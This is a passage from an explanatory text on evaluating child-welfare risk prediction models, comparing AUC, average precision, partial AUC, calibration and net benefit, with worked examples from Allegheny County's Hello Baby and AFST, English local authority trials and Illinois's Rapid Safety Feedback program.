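Suppose two models each rank ten families, two of whom have the outcome. The first model ranks those two 1st and 5th. The PPV is 1/1 at 1st place and 2/5 at 5th, so the average precision is 0.70. The second model ranks them 2nd and 4th, which gives PPVs of 1/2 and 2/4 and an average precision of 0.50. Both models have an AUC of 0.81, because each correctly orders 13 of the 16 pairs of one family with the outcome and one without. The first model has the higher average precision because its top-ranked family has the outcome.

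A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 whatever the base rate, but its average precision is roughly the base rate. An average precision of 0.20 would therefore be very good for an outcome that affects 2% of people and no better than chance for one that affects 20%.

We can roughly estimate Hello Baby's average precision from its published tiers. A normal curve fitted through the two thresholds gives about 0.20, or 11 times the chance level of 0.018. This estimate depends heavily on how the model orders families within the Priority tier, which we cannot determine from the two thresholds.

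### Does the AUC flatter models of rare outcomes?

Hello Baby has an AUC of 0.93 and an average precision of about 0.20, and a reader may suspect that one of these figures is wrong. Many researchers have blamed the AUC. In *The precision–recall curve*, Ozenne, Subtil and Maucort-Boulch simulated a diagnostic marker at different levels of prevalence and concluded that the ROC curve is optimistic for rare diseases. In *Revisiting performance metrics for prediction with rare outcomes*, Adhikari, Normand and colleagues (2021) warn that the AUC and other common measures of accuracy can mislead when outcomes are rare. They add that developers generally design machine learning methods to maximize the AUC.

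The best argument for this view is that easy cases can inflate AUC. Sofaer, Hoeting and Jarnevich (2019), in *The area under the precision‐recall curve as a performance metric*, study models that predict where a species lives. If researchers widen the map, they add many places far outside the species' range, which nearly any model will rank low. Precision-recall area reduces this problem because it ignores true negatives.

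The same thing could happen in a county if an evaluator doubled the number of children in Hello Baby's test set who stayed at home by adding families with no realistic chance of a removal. If the model ranked all the added children below every removed child, the AUC would rise from 0.93 to 0.965, but average precision would stay the same. Outreach workers would also visit the same families if the county kept the same threshold.

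McDermott and colleagues reject the general claim that precision-recall area is the better measure for imbalanced data. McDermott and colleagues write both measures in terms of the FPR, with the threshold set at the score of each person who has the outcome in turn:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (FPR / flag rate)

Here p is the base rate, which is the same for every model tested on the same people. Apart from p, the only difference is the division by the flag rate. The flag rate is small near the top of the list, so a false positive there counts much more.

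Correcting the order of two adjacent entries raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranked list. In the Hello Baby test, the same correction would raise average precision about 19 times as much at the end of the Priority tier as at the end of the Family Center tier. The two measures differ in this way at every base rate. The better weighting depends on how the agency will use the list, so imbalance alone is a poor reason to prefer either measure.

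Average precision gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, which seems sensible for a program with a fixed number of places. But it also gives great weight to whether a family ranks 10th or 20th, and Hello Baby would make the family the same offer either way.

McDermott and colleagues also prove that the area under the precision-recall curve can favor groups with a higher base rate. When the outcome becomes rare enough in one group, and the model's probabilities for that group are accurate, the correction to the ranking that most improves the overall area will almost certainly be within the other group. A developer who uses this measure to choose between models could therefore keep improving the ranking of the group with the higher base rate and neglect the group with the lower one.

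They tested this with simulated groups whose base rates were 5% and 1%. Repeatedly choosing the change that most improved precision-recall area made the two groups' AUCs diverge, and in one version the low-rate group's AUC fell. Choosing by overall AUC improved both groups together. Each simulated group had only 100 or 200 people, so the low-rate group would have had only one or two cases. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups' base rates were similar and matched the prediction where they differed more. In Los Angeles, where removal rates differ widely between racial groups, an evaluator should at least calculate average precision within each group as well as overall, and compare each group's figure with its base rate.

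In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) go further in defending the AUC. They reviewed 32 measures for an international group of statisticians and wrote that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" (AUROC is another name for the AUC). They argue that it measures how well a model separates people with the outcome from people without it, and that nobody should expect it to reflect the consequences of errors as well. They add that the area under the precision-recall curve has no clear interpretation, depends on the base rate and ignores true negatives, which usually matter in medicine. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics: AUC Is Not the Problem* (2024) also defends the AUC.

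The complaint about interpretation seems overstated, since average precision is the average PPV at the points where the ranked list reaches a case. Van Calster and colleagues also illustrate their measures with ovarian tumors, 49% of which were malignant, so their example does not test how the measures behave when an outcome is rare. But their main argument does not depend on the example. Hello Baby's AUC means that the model ranks the case above the non-case in 93% of pairs, and it is a mistake to infer from this that most flags are right. Van Calster and colleagues say that no AUC is high enough to establish that a model is useful, and they recommend reporting it with a check of calibration and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit.

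### Four English authorities and a bar of 0.65

The reported results of one influential study depended on the choice of measure. In September 2020, What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organization, published tests of machine learning in four English local authorities. The models predicted eight outcomes, such as whether a child would go on a child protection plan within 6 to 12 months of a contact. The researchers used three to seven years of case records and, in some versions, the text of social workers' reports.

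Before the analysis, the researchers decided to count a model as a success if its average precision exceeded 0.65. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) reports that none of the 24 models did, although ten had an AUC above 0.65. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* describes four versions for each of the eight outcomes, which would make 32 models, but both articles report that every model failed.

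CYP Now attributes the better AUCs to an "easy win", because the models correctly identified most of the children who were not at risk. That would explain high accuracy better than a high AUC. A model that gave every child the same low score would classify most of them correctly, but its AUC would be 0.5.

Setting the standard in advance was good practice because it stopped the researchers from choosing one that their models happened to meet. But an average precision of 0.65 was very hard to reach because the outcomes were rare. Seven of the eight base rates were between 2% and 7%, and the other was 17%. The next table gives the AUC a model would need to reach that precision if the scores of people with and without the outcome were normally distributed with equal spread.

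| Base rate | Average precision of a random ranking | AUC needed for an average precision of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 17% | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.97 |

So an average precision of 0.65 is a modest standard for a common outcome but an exceptional one for a rare outcome. Hello Baby would almost certainly fail it. Even if the model ranked the removed children in each tier above all the other children in that tier, its average precision would be only about 0.65. Sofaer and colleagues note that no single measure gives an absolute index that researchers can compare across datasets. A fairer test would have set a separate standard for each outcome, such as the share of cases a model had to find within the number of families the authority could visit.

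The models still performed poorly by other standards. Only ten of the 24 had an AUC above 0.65. According to Community Care, they missed, on average, four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten flags were wrong. A social worker who was reassured by the lack of a flag would often be mistaken.

But the figures do not support CYP Now's suggestion that the predictions might be no better than guessing. A model with exactly those averages and a base rate of 5% would be right in 40% of the cases it flagged, compared with 5% for random guesses. Its likelihood ratio would be about 13, the same as Hello Baby's. This is only a rough guide, because the averages combine outcomes with different base rates. Such a model might help an authority find a few families at high risk, but it could not safely rule anyone out.

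A later English model had a similar PPV but was much less informative. *Identifying Early Help Referrals for Local Authorities with Machine Learning* (Lima Neto, Bailiss and colleagues, 2023) used 14,360 records from Leicestershire to predict which young people the county would select for its most intensive family support. The model had a TPR of 83% and a PPV of 38%. Because 33% of the young people received that support, the PPV was only five percentage points higher than it would have been if the model had flagged people at random. The three rates imply that the model flagged about 72% of the young people, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

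### Partial AUC

A partial AUC is the area under part of the ROC curve, usually where the FPR is low. Gorham, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms Identifying Children at Increased Risk*, used it to compare algorithms that predict which children will enter out-of-home placement within a year. They studied 31,518 children on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people on low incomes, in two mostly rural Ohio counties. Of these, 327 (1.0%) had a placement.

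The best model had an AUC of 0.78. Its partial AUC, for FPRs of 10% or less, was 0.60. The researchers chose that range because the program's existing rules flag about 12% of children, and they thought a higher FPR would waste staff time.

The 0.60 looks poor beside the 0.78, but the two numbers are hard to compare. The raw area over this range could not exceed 0.10, so the researchers rescaled it to make 0.5 the value for a random ranking and 1 the value for a perfect one. The usual rescaling is

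corrected partial AUC = ½ × [1 + (A − 0.005) / (0.10 − 0.005)]

where A is the raw area, 0.005 is the area for a random ranking and 0.10 is the area for a perfect one. A corrected value of 0.60 means that A is 0.024, so the average TPR over the range was 24%. A random ranking would average 5%. On the same scale, the curve fitted to Hello Baby's two thresholds gives about 0.76, or an average TPR of 54%. Hello Baby's developers had the parents' records as well as the child's, while the Ohio researchers could use only facts about the child and the neighborhood.

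Van Calster and colleagues object to partial AUCs because the lowest acceptable TPR or TNR depends on the other rate and on the base rate. For example, a requirement to find 90% of cases may be unreasonable if the agency would have to flag too many people to meet it. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that partial AUCs have no basis in decision theory and lose the simple interpretation of the full AUC.

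The objection has less force for the Ohio study. When 99% of children are never placed, the FPR is almost the same as the share of all children whom the model wrongly flags, so limiting the FPR effectively limits the workload. This would work much less well for the AFST, because about a fifth of its test referrals led to a removal and correct flags would take up much of the staff's time. Even in Ohio, the partial AUC averages over thresholds much stricter than the program would use. The TPR at a flag rate of 12% would be easier to understand and could be compared directly with the existing rules.

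### What rebalancing the data does

Developers often respond to imbalance by changing the data. They may discard most of the records of people without the outcome (undersampling), copy the records of people with it (oversampling) or create artificial cases that resemble the real ones. The effects depend on whether they change the test data or the training data.

Rebalancing the test data produces a PPV that doesn't apply to the population the agency will screen. Suppose an evaluator tested Hello Baby on 5,000 removed children and 5,000 others. At the same TPR and FPR, the model would flag 2,705 of the removed children and about 205 of the others, for a PPV of 93%, compared with 20% in the real population. The estimated average precision would rise from about 0.20 to about 0.92. The AUC would stay at 0.93, so a reader couldn't tell from it that the data had been rebalanced. An evaluator should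 compare the base rate in the test data with the base rate in the population the agency will screen.

Rebalancing the training data mainly changes the predicted probabilities. If half of the training cases are removals, the predicted odds for every family are about 54 times the true odds. This would badly mislead a caseworker, who would see a predicted risk of 50% for a family with a true risk of 1.8%, and 93% for a family with a true risk of 20%.

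When developers have sampled at random within each outcome group, a simple formula restores the true probabilities:

true odds = predicted odds × [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

Here p is the base rate in the population and q is the share of events in the rebalanced training data. For Hello Baby, with training data rebalanced to half events, a predicted risk of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by 54 gives odds of about 1 to 6, or a true risk of 14%. The formula may not work for models trained on artificial cases, because those cases are not a random sample of real ones. Developers of these models need to recalibrate the probabilities on data that has not been rebalanced.

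The correction does not change the ranking of the families, so a developer who forgets to apply it will get the same AUC and average precision. Only comparing predicted with observed risks would reveal the error.

Rebalancing is appealing in large part because many programs, by default, flag only people whose predicted risk exceeds 50%, and few people reach that level when the outcome is uncommon. Training on balanced data raises the predictions, so more people exceed the threshold. Lowering the threshold also flags more people, but without distorting the probabilities. In Leicestershire, Lima Neto and colleagues lowered the threshold of their logistic regression from 0.5 to 0.25 without having to retrain the model. The average TPR rose from 16% to 82%, while the PPV fell from 50% to 38%.

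Undersampling also wastes data. To balance Hello Baby's training data, the developers would have had to discard the records of about 98% of the children who stayed at home. This can be worth doing when a dataset is too large to process, but it adds no information about the children who were removed from home.

### How many events are enough

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues list class imbalance among the reasons to distrust an AUC, because the estimate varies widely when one outcome is much rarer than the other. This is true if the sample size is fixed, since a lower event rate then means fewer events. It doesn't settle whether a rare outcome is still a problem in a very large dataset.

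Minus and colleagues (*Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, January 2026) used a simulation to separate the two. They took real patient characteristics from their suicide data, including 149 predictors, and simulated which patients later attempted suicide. They varied the sample from 5,000 to 1 million visits and the event rate from 0.46% to 1.84%. For each combination, they fitted three kinds of model 2,500 times. They estimated each model's AUC from the training sample by cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest) and compared it with the model's AUC on 1.6 million new visits.

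The error in the AUC depended on the number of events. With about 1,000 events, the average error was close to zero at every event rate, and the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The error in the TPR also depended on the number of events, and the error in the TNR depended on the number of people without an event. The PPV and accuracy depended on the event rate even in large samples.

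This is good evidence that rarity alone does not make an AUC unreliable, but it does not address the complaint that even a reliable AUC may be the wrong thing to measure. The figure of 1,000 is specific to these models and predictors, so an evaluator should not treat it as a general minimum.

Having too few events can also make the model itself worse. At an event rate of 0.92%, a sample of 5,000 visits contains about 46 attempts, fewer than the number of predictors. Ordinary logistic regression trained on such samples had a true AUC of 0.57. Ridge regression, which shrinks the weights to stop the model fitting chance patterns, reached 0.81 with the same number of events. With about 9,200 events, ordinary regression was slightly better, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.84 for ridge regression.

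Minus and colleagues' results support a common guideline that ordinary logistic regression needs at least ten events per predictor. Hello Baby's training data had about 12 removals for each of the 59 predictors in the final model, but only 1.5 for each of the 459 candidates. The second ratio is more relevant because the developers used the same data to choose the 59. Using a separate test set keeps that selection from inflating the reported AUC, but the selection can still overfit the model.

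### Confidence intervals for Hello Baby

With a separate test set, the number of events mainly determines how wide the confidence intervals are. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula in 1982 for the standard error of an AUC, which measures how much the estimate would vary between samples:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

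A is the AUC, n₁ the number of people with the outcome and n₀ the number without it.

Hello Baby's test included about 244 children who were removed from home and 12,911 who were not. The standard error of the AUC is 0.011, and the 95% interval runs from 0.91 to 0.95, slightly wider than the published one. If the evaluator kept only 244 of the 12,911 children who stayed at home, the standard error would rise only to 0.012. Losing half of the removed children instead would raise it to 0.016.

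The next table gives intervals for the rates at the Priority threshold, calculated with the standard Wilson method for a proportion.

| Measure | Count | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 132 of 244 removed children | 54% | 48% to 60% |
| FPR | 530 of 12,911 other children | 4.1% | 3.8% to 4.5% |
| PPV | 132 of 662 flagged children | 20% | 17% to 23% |

The TPR is the least certain of the three because its denominator contains only removed children. An evaluator needs about 385 removals to estimate a TPR near 50% to within five percentage points. Roughly 240 of the children born in Allegheny County each year are removed by age three, so the evaluator would need about 19 months of births and then three more years to observe the outcomes. The uncertainty is greater for the most serious harms. In the first AFST's data, hotline staff had screened out 10 of the 21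 cases involving a death or near-death, or 48%, with a 95% interval of 28% to 68%.

All these calculations assume that events are independent. Removals of siblings are not independent, so Hello Baby's true intervals are probably somewhat wider. Repeated records of the same child can cause a much larger error.

Gorham and colleagues' analysis of Ohio data probably treats each month as a separate case when calculating the confidence interval, although one child's records change little from month to month. They had 833,557 monthly records, 5,470 of them in the placement group, and reported a 95% interval of 0.77 to 0.79 for their best AUC. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives exactly that interval with the monthly counts, but gives 0.75 to 0.81 with the counts of children (327 placed and 31,191 others). Resampling whole children, or whole families where siblings appear, would avoid treating related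 records as separate cases.

Comparisons between groups rely on even fewer events. Only 43 of the placed children in Ohio were Black, compared with 266 who were white. In three of the four models, Gorham and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' partial AUCs. But with only 43 placed Black children, a model could perform noticeably worse for Black families without a test detecting it, and the researchers saw a worrying gap in the full ROC curves.

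## Choosing and judging the threshold

An agency must pick a threshold to turn a ranking of families into a list of flags. Agencies generally set it by flagging as many families as they can serve, applying a statistical rule, or weighing the harm of a missed case against that of a false flag. Any threshold implies some view of how bad each error is, even if nobody at the agency has stated one.

### Capacity and statistical rules

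Hello Baby's Priority tier takes the top 5% of scores because the county built the program to that size. A capacity threshold keeps the workload steady and requires only a ranking, so it works even if the model's probabilities are wrong. But it doesn't establish whether the lowest-scoring family selected is worth visiting.

The normal curve fitted to Hello Baby's two published thresholds roughly implies that a family right at the cutoff for the highest-scoring 5% of births has about an 11% risk of removal. If the county thought a visit worthwhile at a risk of 5% or more, it would need places for about 10% of births. If it thought a visit worthwhile only at a risk of 20% or more, it would need places for about 2%, and visiting the rest of the top 5% would do more harm than good.

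Statistical rules also depend on a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, even though they look more objective. Many programs flag anyone whose predicted risk exceeds 50%, which is right only if a missed case and a false flag are equally bad. Gorham and colleagues accepted a false positive rate of up to 10% for their Ohio model. Only 1% of the children there entered a placement, so a threshold at that limit would produce more than nine false flags for each true one, even if the model caught every placement.

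### The total cost of errors

Suppose the agency puts a cost on each error: C_FN for a missed case and C_FP for a false flag. The total cost at a given threshold is

total cost = C_FN × n_yes × (1 − TPR) + C_FP × n_no × FPR

Here n_yes is the number of people who have the outcome and n_no is the number who do not. The first term is the number of misses times the cost of each, and the second is the number of false flags times the cost of each.

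Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues print this equation with n_yes and n_no swapped. They add that the expression counts the misclassified people when the two costs are equal, so it is easy to check. Per 10,000 births, Hello Baby misses 83 removals and wrongly flags 402 families, a total of 485 errors. With both costs set to 1, the equation above gives 485, while the printed version gives about 4,500.

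The best threshold is the one with the lowest total cost. Imagine lowering the threshold slightly, so that the TPR rises by a small amount ΔTPR and the FPR by ΔFPR. The agency catches n_yes × ΔTPR more cases and wrongly flags n_no × ΔFPR more people. The change is worthwhile as long as

C_FN × n_yes × ΔTPR > C_FP × n_no × ΔFPR

On a smooth ROC curve, the agency should stop where the two sides are equal. Rearranging gives the slope of the curve at that point:

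ΔTPR / ΔFPR = (n_no / n_yes) × (C_FP / C_FN)

(Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues swap the counts here too.) The rarer the outcome, the steeper the slope at the best point, and ROC curves are usually steepest near the left-hand edge, where few people are flagged. For Hello Baby, n_no / n_yes is 54. If a missed removal is nine times as bad as a false flag, the county should set the threshold where the slope is 54 / 9 = 6. At that point, raising FPR by one percentage point raises TPR by six.

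### The Youden index

One popular rule is to choose the threshold that maximizes TPR + TNR. Researchers usually subtract 1 from the sum and call the result the Youden index. It equals TPR − FPR, so it is highest where the two rates rise equally fast and the slope of the ROC curve is 1. Putting a slope of 1 into the equation gives

C_FN / C_FP = n_no / n_yes

At Hello Baby's base rate of 1.8%, that ratio is 9,819 / 181, or 54. Maximizing the Youden index therefore treats a missed removal as 54 times as bad as a false flag. To maximize it on the fitted curve, the county would have to flag about 19% of births, nearly four times as many as the Priority tier, and about 9% of the flags would be correct.

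A ratio of 54 might be defensible for a voluntary offer, but the rule derives it from the base rate alone. On the AFST's test referrals, where the base rate is 21.1%, the same rule implies that a missed removal is only 3.7 times as bad as a needless investigation. Van Calster and colleagues call the search for such an optimum inconsistent with decision theory. They recommend starting from the decision the model is meant to support and the consequences of each kind of error.

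### Threshold probability

It is easier to think about those consequences for one family at a time. Let B be the benefit of flagging a family whose child a court would otherwise remove, compared with not flagging it. Let H be the harm of flagging a family whose child would have stayed at home anyway. If the family's risk is p, flagging does more good than harm on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

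The two sides are equal when the odds p / (1 − p) equal H / B. The risk at which that happens is the threshold probability:

threshold probability = H / (H + B)

B is the same quantity as C_FN, because a missed family loses the benefit the agency would have provided, and H is the same quantity as C_FP. At the best point on the ROC curve, a family at the threshold has exactly this risk.

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10%, which means they would accept nine unnecessary advanced operations to perform one on a patient who needs it. Clinicians in different countries gave thresholds from 5% (19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones). Reporting a range like this is more honest than reporting a single figure,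 and an evaluator can test whether the model is useful across all of it.

For a program like Hello Baby, B depends on how well the offer works. Suppose officials judge that preventing one removal is worth making 100 needless offers, and that the program prevents one removal for every 10 families it correctly flags. A correct flag is then worth 10 needless offers, so the threshold probability is 1 / 11, or 9%. If the program prevented only one removal for every 50 correct flags, a correct flag would be worth 2 needless offers, and the threshold probability would be 1 / 3, or 33%.

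### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit uses the threshold probability, t, to put true and false flags on one scale:

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of people screened. At a threshold probability of 10%, t / (1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel one true positive. Hello Baby's Priority flag produces 98 true positives and 402 false positives per 10,000 births, so its net benefit is 98 − 402 / 9, or about 53 per 10,000. Finding 53 of the removals per 10,000 births with no false positives would give the same net benefit.

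An evaluator should compare this figure with two policies that require no model. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero. Flagging everybody finds all 181 removals but wrongly flags 9,819 families, for a net benefit of 181 − 9,819 / 9, or about −910 per 10,000. The next table repeats the calculation at other threshold probabilities and adds a wider flag covering both the Priority and Family Center tiers.

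| Threshold probability | False flags that cancel one true flag | Flag Priority tier | Flag top two tiers | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | 96 | 162 | 132 |
| 1% | 99 | 94 | 148 | 82 |
| 2% | 49 | 90 | 120 | −19 |
| 5% | 19 | 77 | 31 | −336 |
| 10% | 9 | 53 | −131 | −910 |
| 25% | 3 | −36 | −745 | −3,092 |

*Net benefit per 10,000 births; flagging nobody is always zero.*

A decision curve plots net benefit against threshold probability. In the table, each group of flagged families stays the same and only the weight on false flags changes. When a model gives probabilities, the flagged group usually changes with the threshold too. At each threshold probability, the evaluator flags everyone whose predicted risk is at least that high, counts the true and false positives, and calculates the net benefit. The graph also has lines for flagging everybody and flagging nobody,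 which cross where the threshold probability equals the base rate. Only the part of the graph within the range of thresholds that decision makers consider reasonable should affect the choice.

The highest possible net benefit equals the base rate, which is 181 per 10,000 births here. Some researchers divide net benefit by the base rate so that a perfect model scores 1. At a threshold probability of 10%, this converts the Priority flag's net benefit from 53 per 10,000 to 0.29. Van Calster and colleagues note that decision scientists object to this conversion because it hides how common the outcome is. When the outcome is rare, "53 per 10,000" also gives an agency a better idea of what the program could achieve.

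### When a fixed flag is worth using

A fixed flag has a higher net benefit than both flagging nobody and flagging everybody exactly when the threshold probability t is between 1 − NPV and PPV. The proof has two steps and uses TP, FP, FN and TN for the four counts and w for t / (1 − t).

The flag is better than flagging nobody when its net benefit is above zero:

TP − w × FP > 0, so w < TP / FP

TP / FP is the odds that a flag is right, or PPV / (1 − PPV). Because w is the odds of t, or t / (1 − t), the condition w < TP / FP is the same as t < PPV.

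Flagging everybody finds TP + FN cases and wrongly flags FP + TN people. The fixed flag is better when

TP − w × FP > (TP + FN) − w × (FP + TN)

TP and w × FP cancel from both sides, leaving w × TN > FN, or w > FN / TN. That fraction is the odds that an unflagged person has the outcome, so the condition is the same as t > 1 − NPV.

For Hello Baby's Priority flag, 1 − NPV is 83 / 9,500, or 0.9%, and the PPV is 19.6%. The flag is therefore better than both simple policies if a correct flag is worth between about 4 and 113 needless offers. For a voluntary offer, most people would probably choose a value in that range. The upper limit is approximate, because the 95% confidence interval for the PPV runs from 17% to 23%.

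This test is easy to pass, and passing it does not make 5% the right flag rate. The Family Center tier contains about 78 removals among 2,439 families per 10,000 births, a risk of 3.2%. If the threshold probability is below 3.2%, extending the Priority offer to that tier would increase net benefit. At 2%, for example, the Priority flag is better than both simple policies, but the wider flag is better than all three. If the threshold probability is between 3.2% and 19.6%, the Priority flag is the best policy in the table.

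The same calculation gives a range of 12.8% to 47.6% for the AFST's high-risk rule on its test referrals. The rule is better than investigating all of them or none of them if a correct flag is worth about 1.1 to 6.8 needless investigations. Someone who thinks a missed removal is 20 times as bad as a needless investigation should want the county to investigate every referral of this kind, if it has the staff.

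### An offer of help and an investigation

The harm of a false flag depends on what the agency does with it. A family can decline Hello Baby's offer, but it cannot simply opt out when an investigator comes to question the parents and children. Suppose a needless investigation does five times as much harm as a needless offer, while a correct flag does the same good in both cases. A threshold probability of 9% for the offer would then become 33% for the investigation. At 33%, using Hello Baby's Priority flag would be worse than flagging no one, since only 20% of the flagged families have a child removed. A county should choose a new threshold before using a list made for voluntary services to select families for investigation.

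Offers can also cause harm. Munro (2019), in *Predictive analytics in child protection*, warns that merely being known to children's services can carry a stigma. During a trial of a national database of children in England, a head teacher illegally used the database to reject applicants who had been in contact with social care. A county that keeps its list of flagged families from schools, landlords and the police lowers H, so it can justify flagging more families.

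Munro also writes that society harshly condemns child protection workers when they leave a child at home and a parent kills the child, but less often condemns them when they remove a child without good grounds. An agency that responds mainly to public criticism will probably set its threshold too low.

Officials who are publicly accountable for both missed cases and needless investigations should choose the threshold, after consulting caseworkers and families who have been through the system. Developers can calculate what each option implies, but they have no special authority to decide how many needless investigations are justified to find one case. The officials should agree on a range of threshold probabilities before seeing which one makes the model look best. A capacity limit can still apply afterwards, but the agency should report it as a limit on staff, not as a finding about which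 families need help.

### Checking calibration

Flagging every family whose predicted risk is above 10% makes sense only if a predicted 10% means a true risk of about 10%. Suppose Hello Baby's model overstated risk so much that families at the bottom of the Family Center tier had a predicted risk of 10%. The county would flag 29% of births instead of 5%, and at a true threshold probability of 10% the net benefit would be −131 per 10,000, much worse than flagging nobody. The AUC would still be 0.93. On the fitted curve, overstating risk this much would take a 19-fold error in the odds, much smaller than the 54-fold error that comes from training on balanced data without correcting the probabilities.

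Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last.

- **Mean calibration** means that the average predicted risk matches the overall rate of events. The evaluator divides the number of events observed by the number expected, which is the sum of all the predicted probabilities. Hello Baby's test births included about 244 removals, so if the predictions summed to 122, the ratio would be 2 and the model would be predicting half the true risk on average.
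- **Weak calibration** also requires the right amount of spread. The evaluator fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the log odds of the predicted risk. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, so the model overstates the highest risks and understates the lowest ones.
- **Moderate calibration** means that among people with any given predicted risk, that share has the event. The usual check is a calibration plot of observed rates against predicted risks, with confidence intervals.
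- **Strong calibration** requires the predictions to be right for every combination of predictor values. In practice no model achieves this, but an evaluator can get closer by making separate plots for groups such as Black and white families.

The ovarian tumor model illustrates the first problem. In one validation study, 23% more tumors were malignant than the model predicted. Van Calster and colleagues also searched the data for the cut-off that minimized total harm, counting a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. With well-calibrated predictions it should have been about 10%, but it was 6% because the model's predictions were too low. Choosing the cut-off this way can compensate for poor calibration, but the probabilities shown to staff will still be wrong.

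Standard calibration plots, which often divide people into ten equal groups by predicted risk, need some adjustment for rare outcomes. In the Hello Baby test, the 9,289 births in the lowest tier included only about seven removals, so most of the ten groups would have about one removal each. The highest group would combine Priority families with others at much lower risk. Narrow groups near the threshold and a few wide ones elsewhere would work better, as would a smooth curve.

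Summary figures can hide errors in the same way. The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across groups, weighted by group size. If a model predicted a 40% risk for Hello Baby's Priority families, whose true risk is 20%, and was exactly right about everyone else, its expected calibration error would be only one percentage point. Van Calster and colleagues also advise against the older Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which can miss serious miscalibration in a small sample and give a statistically significant result for trivial miscalibration in a very large one.

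If a model ranks people well but its probabilities are off, developers can recalibrate it by fitting a simple regression to recent outcomes. When Van Calster and colleagues did this for the tumor model, its TPR at the 10% threshold rose, but its TNR fell and its accuracy got noticeably worse. The probabilities had still improved. Accuracy was a poor measure because it counts both kinds of error equally, while the 10% threshold reflects a judgment that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

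### Scores taken for probabilities in Illinois

The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services used Rapid Safety Feedback, a system from the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and a for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology, to score children reported to the abuse hotline from 1 to 100. According to a *Chicago Tribune* investigation quoted in *DCFS says it’s scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017), the department said the scores rated the risk of death or severe injury within two years. Staff saw the scores as percentages. More than 4,100 children were assigned a probability of 90% or more, and 369, all under nine, were assigned 100%. The alerts alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers. The developer later said the percentages were not probabilities.

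Eckerd Connects did not dispute the counts. It pointed out that 4,100 was less than 3% of the more than 150,000 cases it had analyzed over two years. It explained that the scores measured how closely a child's case matched past cases of death or severe maltreatment, not the chance of such an outcome. It also acknowledged that the department's portal had confusing wording, which it said it had corrected.

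The 3% is a flag rate, so it doesn't measure how many of the flags were right. If the percentages had been true probabilities, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would have been expected to die or suffer serious injury within two years. That is hard to believe for one state. Vaithianathan and colleagues cite about 1,800 maltreatment deaths a year nationally, although the Illinois count would also include serious injuries. Adding up the predicted probabilities before launch and comparing the total with past records could have revealed the problem.

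The department ended the program in December 2017. Its director, Beverly Walker, told the *Tribune* that it "didn't seem to be predicting much", the Associated Press (2017) reported. The Chronicle of Social Change named two children under two who had died without a high-risk rating, despite several earlier investigations. These deaths are troubling, but they are weak evidence about how well the system ranked children by risk, because any system that flags under 3% of cases will miss some. To estimate the system's TPR, we would need to count all the deaths and serious injuries among the children it scored. Poor data may also have contributed to the missed cases. The *Tribune* found data entry errors in two of the cases, and the system failed to link many children's investigations to those of their siblings.

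### What a score from 1 to 20 hides

Allegheny County avoids false percentages by giving ranks from 1 to 20 in both its models, but ranks can also mislead because the same rank can mean different levels of risk in each model. A score of 20 corresponds to a removal rate of about 20% in Hello Baby and about 55% in the second AFST, according to the 2019 report by Vaithianathan and colleagues.

Risk also rises very unevenly from one score to the next. In Hello Baby, families scoring 1 to 14 have an average removal risk of less than one in a thousand, so the difference between a 3 and a 13 hardly matters. Near the top of the scale, a single point, such as from 19 to 20, could matter a great deal.

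The scale can also go out of date. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the AFST, points out that a score of 20 on a 2021 referral meant a risk in the top 5% of referrals from 2010 to 2014. If the families reported in 2021 had longer records than those reported a decade earlier, more than 5% of children could score 20, even if the risk of removal had not changed. An agency that wants to keep using ranks should display the observed removal rate beside each score and update it regularly.

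### The AFST's high-risk rule

The AFST's high-risk rule converts these ranks into a default decision to investigate. When a referral's highest score is above 17 and it includes a child aged 16 or under, the screener sees a high-risk label instead of the number and cannot tell an 18 from a 20. A supervisor who overrides the default must explain why in writing. The age limit is ambiguous because the 2019 report defines it as "16 years or younger" but the on-screen label is "Under Age 16".

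The audit gives the example of a family whose children are 5, 10 and 15 years old and score 5, 10 and 18. The report of neglect concerns the five-year-old, who has the lowest score, but the whole family gets the high-risk label because the label is based on the highest score, the 15-year-old's. The county has a reason to consider every child, because a policy older than the AFST requires its staff to assess all the children on a referral.

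The rule also makes larger families more likely to be flagged. By design, about 15% of child records score above 17. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a referral with three children would have a 39% chance of including at least one such score. Siblings' scores are usually similar, so the real figure is lower, but still above 15%.

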